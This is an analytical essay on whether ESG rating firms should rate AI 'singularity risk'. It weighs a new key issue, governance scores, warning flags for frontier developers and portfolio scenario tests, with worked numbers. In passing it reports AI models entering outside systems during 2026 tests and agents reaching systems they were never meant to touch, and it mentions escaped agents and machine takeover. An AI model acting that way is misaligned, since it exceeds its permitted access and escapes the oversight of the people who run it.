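In April 2023 Mary Manning, a portfolio manager at Alphinity, said that AI would arguably be a greater threat than climate change if people "get AI wrong" and sentient machines start to take over (Dew, 2023, *AI presents greater threat than climate change*). She was comparing the worst case for each and did not say how likely either was.

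The comparison depends on the probability that AI destroys everything. If climate change were certain to reduce world output permanently by a tenth, and AI had a 1% chance of destroying everything, the expected loss from climate change would be ten times larger. At a 10% chance the two would be equal. Dario Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% would make the expected loss from AI at least as large as that from climate change, and counting deaths would increase AI's relative importance further. A sceptic who thinks the chance is one in a thousand can reject the claim and still agree with Manning about everything else.

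Events since 2023 have made one part of Manning's worry less important and another part more so. Assessing the risk doesn't require deciding whether machines can become sentient, because models entered outside companies' systems during tests in 2026 without anyone establishing that they had feelings. Alphinity itself took a more modest view. Its sustainability manager, Jessica Cairns, said in the same report that AI is "not an ESG risk by itself" and pointed to bad data, gender bias and product safety. The framework Alphinity later built with CSIRO deals mainly with such harms.

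Pension funds have a better argument for including singularity risk, because some of their members will not retire for 40 years. A 0.2% yearly chance of a catastrophe amounts to 0.6% over three years but about 8% over 40. Ratings and valuations both give less weight to distant issues. At a discount rate of 8%, a loss 40 years away counts for less than a twentieth of the same loss today. Members who will need their pensions in 2066 have no reason to discount that loss so heavily.

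A long investment horizon gives trustees good reason to study singularity risk, but it doesn't justify including the risk now in a rating that can be updated every year. Raters could add it when the danger came closer, though they might have little warning. Anthropic already tells investors that its models help build the next ones, so a fund with a five-year horizon has reason to ask about this too.

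Owners of the whole market have the strongest case for including singularity risk in ratings. *From voluntary to mandatory, are the ESG disclosure frameworks still fertile ground* (2023), an essay by an employee of an ESG rating firm, describes a "universal owner" as a fund so large and diversified that harm caused by one of its companies lowers the value of its others. Suppose all listed companies are worth $100 trillion, and a developer can add $50 billion to its own value by skipping safety tests. Skipping them also adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a survivable disaster that cuts every share price by 60%, an expected cost to all shareholders of $60 billion. A fund that owns 1% of every company gains $500 million on the developer but bears $600 million of the expected cost, leaving it $100 million worse off. It should therefore want the tests done, though someone who owns only the developer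 should not.

Diversification protects investors less than it used to. In CNA's *Anthropic’s record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights growing risks* (2026), the finance academic Marta Khomyn estimates that about 44% of the S&P 500 depends on AI. AI companies have also become the biggest borrowers in the bond market. Five of them accounted for 11% of new highly rated US corporate bonds in 2026, up from 2% in 2024. A credit rating describes one borrower's chance of default and does not account for several defaulting together.

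None of this shows that the risk belongs in a company's letter grade. A fund that owns every company isn't choosing between them, so a grade relative to the industry doesn't help it much. Khomyn points out that disclosure helps only if investors can price a risk and avoid it, and argues that they can do neither here. Khomyn proposes regulation that requires independent tests before release and sets clear liability when AI agents cause harm.

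Large owners could lobby for such rules and pressure companies in the meantime. Marcel Stötzel of Fidelity, quoted in *Why firms need to scratch the surface of their AI investments* (2023), said big investors had already changed companies' behaviour on climate change and employee welfare. Shareholder votes have a much less encouraging record at founder-controlled AI companies.

### The case against including it

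The most common objection is that a singularity is speculation. In *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, published in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, Naudé (2022) called a singularity and existential risk from AI "still science fiction". But Naudé wanted economists to study the subject so that it would not lose credibility by being associated with longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions.

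Naudé argued that AI systems posed little danger as long as they operated in "small worlds", settings such as a board game where a designer can list the possible outcomes in advance. That was a fair description of most AI in 2022. By late 2026, developers were running agents on real computer networks, where nobody can list the outcomes, and some of those agents had entered systems they were never meant to touch. This reason for reassurance no longer applies. But an agent that breaks into a server is still very far from an intelligence explosion, so Naudé's objection still holds against anyone who claims to know the odds or date of one.

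Naudé also uses a story called Pascal's mugging to warn about tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes. A mugger who has forgotten to bring a weapon offers to return with $1 million if a passer-by hands over the $10 in their wallet. If the passer-by thinks there is a 0.01% chance that the mugger will keep the promise, the expected payment is $100, and handing over the $10 looks rational. (Naudé gives the chance as 0.0001%, but that would make the expected payment $1.) A rater who multiplied a guess about extinction by a near-infinite loss would make the same mistake, and the singularity would outweigh every other issue. Raters avoid this by limiting the weight of each issue, however large the possible harm.

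AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates the effects of AI on society, objects to the attention that extreme scenarios attract. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, say they take long-term risks seriously but reject focusing only on artificial general intelligence. They think calculations about extinction look more exact than they are, because the probabilities come from polls of experts rather than repeated trials. They add that worrying about extinction suits AI companies, because either the technology stays under control and profits continue, or it does not and profits no longer matter.

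That last argument overlooks serious accidents that people survive. Such an accident could bring lawsuits, bans and a collapse in AI shares, all of which would hurt a company's owners. The point about false precision is harder to answer. A score of 4.3 out of 10 for singularity risk would look as reliable as a score for carbon emissions, and few users would learn that it rested on opinion.

There is some evidence that extreme scenarios crowd out other concerns. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* criticizes a UN Security Council meeting on AI's existential risks for leaving out AI's effects on work and society, though the Council's peace and security mandate partly explains the omission. In a rating, giving a new issue 5% of the weight cuts every other issue's weight by a twentieth, so privacy's would fall from 30% to 28.5%, a small loss.

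Analysts' limited time is a bigger worry. A fund manager may get an hour a year with a company and ask six questions. If two are about a singularity, discrimination or the treatment of data workers may not come up. A rating firm with room for only one new AI issue should choose the harms of systems already in use, because impact ratios and reported data breaches meet the five tests far better. Some requests cover both kinds of risk. For example, a company that must report AI incidents to outsiders by a deadline will report biased decisions as well as escaped agents, if the definition of an incident includes both.

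The last objection is political, since critics could easily ridicule a rating firm that added a score for machines taking over. When the 2023 essay on ESG frameworks called the industry's long-term prospects promising, a reader replied that this overlooked growing US hostility to ESG. Europe has since retreated too. S&P Global's *ISSB nature disclosures, EU deforestation rule amendments, Australia to streamline sustainability reporting* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the European Commission proposed cutting the compulsory data points in its reporting standards by over 60%. The Commission has also withdrawn a planned law on companies' environmental claims after political pushback, according to Legal 500's *ESG Insights* (2026).

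The backlash is uneven, however. S&P Global counted 28 jurisdictions that had adopted the ISSB's standards by 22 April 2026, up from 21 at the start of the year. Opponents of ESG mostly object to the cost and to what they see as politics in investment decisions. Neither objection applies to a risk to pension savings if trustees treat it as an ordinary financial risk, as the UK's pensions watchdog has done with AI without using the term ESG.

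### A new key issue

A rating firm could make singularity risk a key issue alongside carbon emissions. If the issue had a 5% weight, scoring 8 on it instead of 2 would raise a company's weighted average by 0.3 points (6 × 0.05). That is about a fifth of the width of an MSCI letter band, which is about 1.43 points.

MSCI assigns letters after adjusting scores for industry, which widens the gap. With the range of 3.0 to 7.5 used earlier for software companies, the 0.3-point gap becomes 0.3 × 10/4.5, or 0.67 points, a little under half a band. Two otherwise identical companies would get different letters slightly less than half the time, and never more than one letter apart. A more realistic difference of two points in the score would change the letter about 16% of the time.

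The software company from the earlier example had a weighted average of 6.09 and an A. If the new issue takes 5% of the weight and the company scores 2 on it, the average is 0.95 × 6.09 + 0.05 × 2, or 5.89, and the adjusted score is 6.4. If it scores 8, the average is 6.19 and the adjusted score is 7.1. Both adjusted scores still earn an A, so an investor who looked only at the letter would not know that the issue existed.

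The weight would have to be about 11% to guarantee that scores of 2 and 8 lead to different letter ratings. That would be more than twice the weight that carbon emissions had in that example, for a risk that nobody can measure.

MSCI's formula also limits how high a developer can score. A company with the maximum exposure of 10 scores 7 − (10 − 10), or 7, with perfect management and 2 with average management of 5. This limit is sensible, since good controls shouldn't cancel out the danger entirely. But the hundreds of software companies that build no frontier models would all score alike, so the issue would distinguish only the few that do.

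### Governance scores and warning flags

Raters could instead add AI oversight to the governance score, which covers every company. They would check only whether a board has someone responsible for AI and a way to stop an AI system, so they would not need to forecast a singularity. The effect on the grade would also be small. If weak oversight took 0.2 points off a governance score with a 40% weight, the company's weighted average would fall by 0.08.

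This design rewards companies for paperwork. The rating employee's essay includes a sample questionnaire that asks whether a company develops high-risk AI, which guidelines it follows and how often it publishes reports on data bias. The employee expects AI companies to learn to score well without becoming safer, as companies already do with other disclosures. The questionnaire would also assess a bakery and a frontier AI developer in much the same way.

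A warning flag would avoid both the averaging and the comparison with peers. The rating firm would print it beside the letter, for frontier developers only. California's frontier AI law already offers a definition, based on the computing power used to train a model (more than 10²⁶ operations) and yearly revenue (more than $500 million). The flag could start as red and turn amber once the company had met four conditions that outsiders can check:

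- an evaluator who may publish bad results
- a named body that can halt a release
- a deadline for reporting incidents
- measurable thresholds for dangerous abilities

It would never disappear while the company went on building such models.

Flags also have drawbacks. A strict definition would leave chipmakers and cloud companies unflagged, even though they supply the developers and own large stakes in them. If every developer kept a red flag for years, investors would stop noticing. Some flagged companies are among the largest in the market, so a fund that excluded them could drift far from its index. Many funds would therefore buy them despite the flag.

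### Testing the whole portfolio

Scenario analysis assesses risk across the whole fund rather than company by company. In October 2026 the UK's Pensions Regulator published guidance on AI concentration risk, described in Actuarial Post's *TPR guidance on “hidden” AI risks in pension portfolios*. The regulator expects trustees to add up their AI exposure across all assets, test the portfolio against a "severe but plausible" market, and check whether diversification would still work in a downturn. A&O Shearman's *UK Pensions* (2026) adds that trustees should look at index funds, which become more concentrated as AI companies grow. Trustees of schemes where members bear the investment risk should also plan how to communicate with members in a crash.

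The regulator is thinking of a slump in AI shares, which is bubble risk, but trustees could use the same method for other scenarios. An invented fund of £100 million has £60 million in an S&P 500 index fund and £40 million in bonds, including £5 million issued by AI companies. By Khomyn's figure, about £26.4 million of the shares depend on AI. The price changes below are assumptions, and another analyst would choose others.

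| Scenario | AI shares | Other shares | AI bonds | Other bonds | Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI earns less than hoped | −50% | −15% | −20% | +3% | −18% |
| Serious accident, then strict limits on AI | −60% | −25% | −30% | 0% | −26% |
| Singularity, listed AI companies keep the gains | +100% | −30% | −25% | −25% | +6% |
| Singularity, unlisted owners take the gains | −20% | −30% | −25% | −25% | −25% |

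In the third scenario the fund grows, but many members might lose their jobs and stop contributing. Trustees who looked only at the fund's value would miss that. The last two rows assume that interest rates rise, which economists dispute, so a careful trustee would run them again with rates falling.

This method is much easier to defend than a score because it does not require probabilities. A row for extinction would be pointless, since no choice of assets would help. The method cannot show which developer is safer, and trustees might dismiss a singularity as implausible and never test it.

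### Leaving it out

A rating firm can also decide that singularity risk fails the tests and leave it out. Its grades would then cover only things it can measure, and they would lose little accuracy because a 5% weight hardly changes the letter grade. MSCI has dropped a systemic issue before. However, investors who see an AAA beside a frontier developer may assume that the firm examined the safety of the developer's models. The firm could prevent most of that confusion, at almost no expense, by stating next to the grade that it does not cover frontier AI risk.

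### Which design suits which purpose

Investors want different things from a rating, which accounts for much of the disagreement over whether to include singularity risk. An analyst who wants to price the risk needs an estimate of losses. A religious order may want to avoid profiting from something dangerous, whatever the effect on returns. A large pension fund may want to change how AI developers behave.

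| Design | Pricing | Ethics | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New key issue | Poor: implies precision without estimating a loss | Poor: good scores elsewhere hide it | Poor: little reward for improving |
| Governance addition | Poor | Poor | Some, at ordinary companies |
| Warning flag | Poor: no size of loss | Good | Good, if the conditions are specific |
| Scenario analysis | Good for disasters people survive | Poor | Some: shows owners what is at stake |
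| Leaving it out | Neutral, if the rater says so | None | None |

The new key issue, though the obvious way to put a singularity beside climate and biodiversity, serves none of the three purposes well. It would be better to flag frontier developers, leave scenario analysis to the funds that own them, and state plainly on every other company's rating that it does not cover the risk. An analyst valuing a single developer would still need to estimate the cost of an accident directly, as in the earlier worked examples.

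Rating firms should reconsider whether to make singularity risk a key issue if the risk is given a price. If governments based developers' licence fees on how dangerous their models were, or insurers quoted developers different premiums, analysts would have a figure that differed between companies and that each company could reduce. Carbon emissions became much easier to rate once some governments started charging for them.
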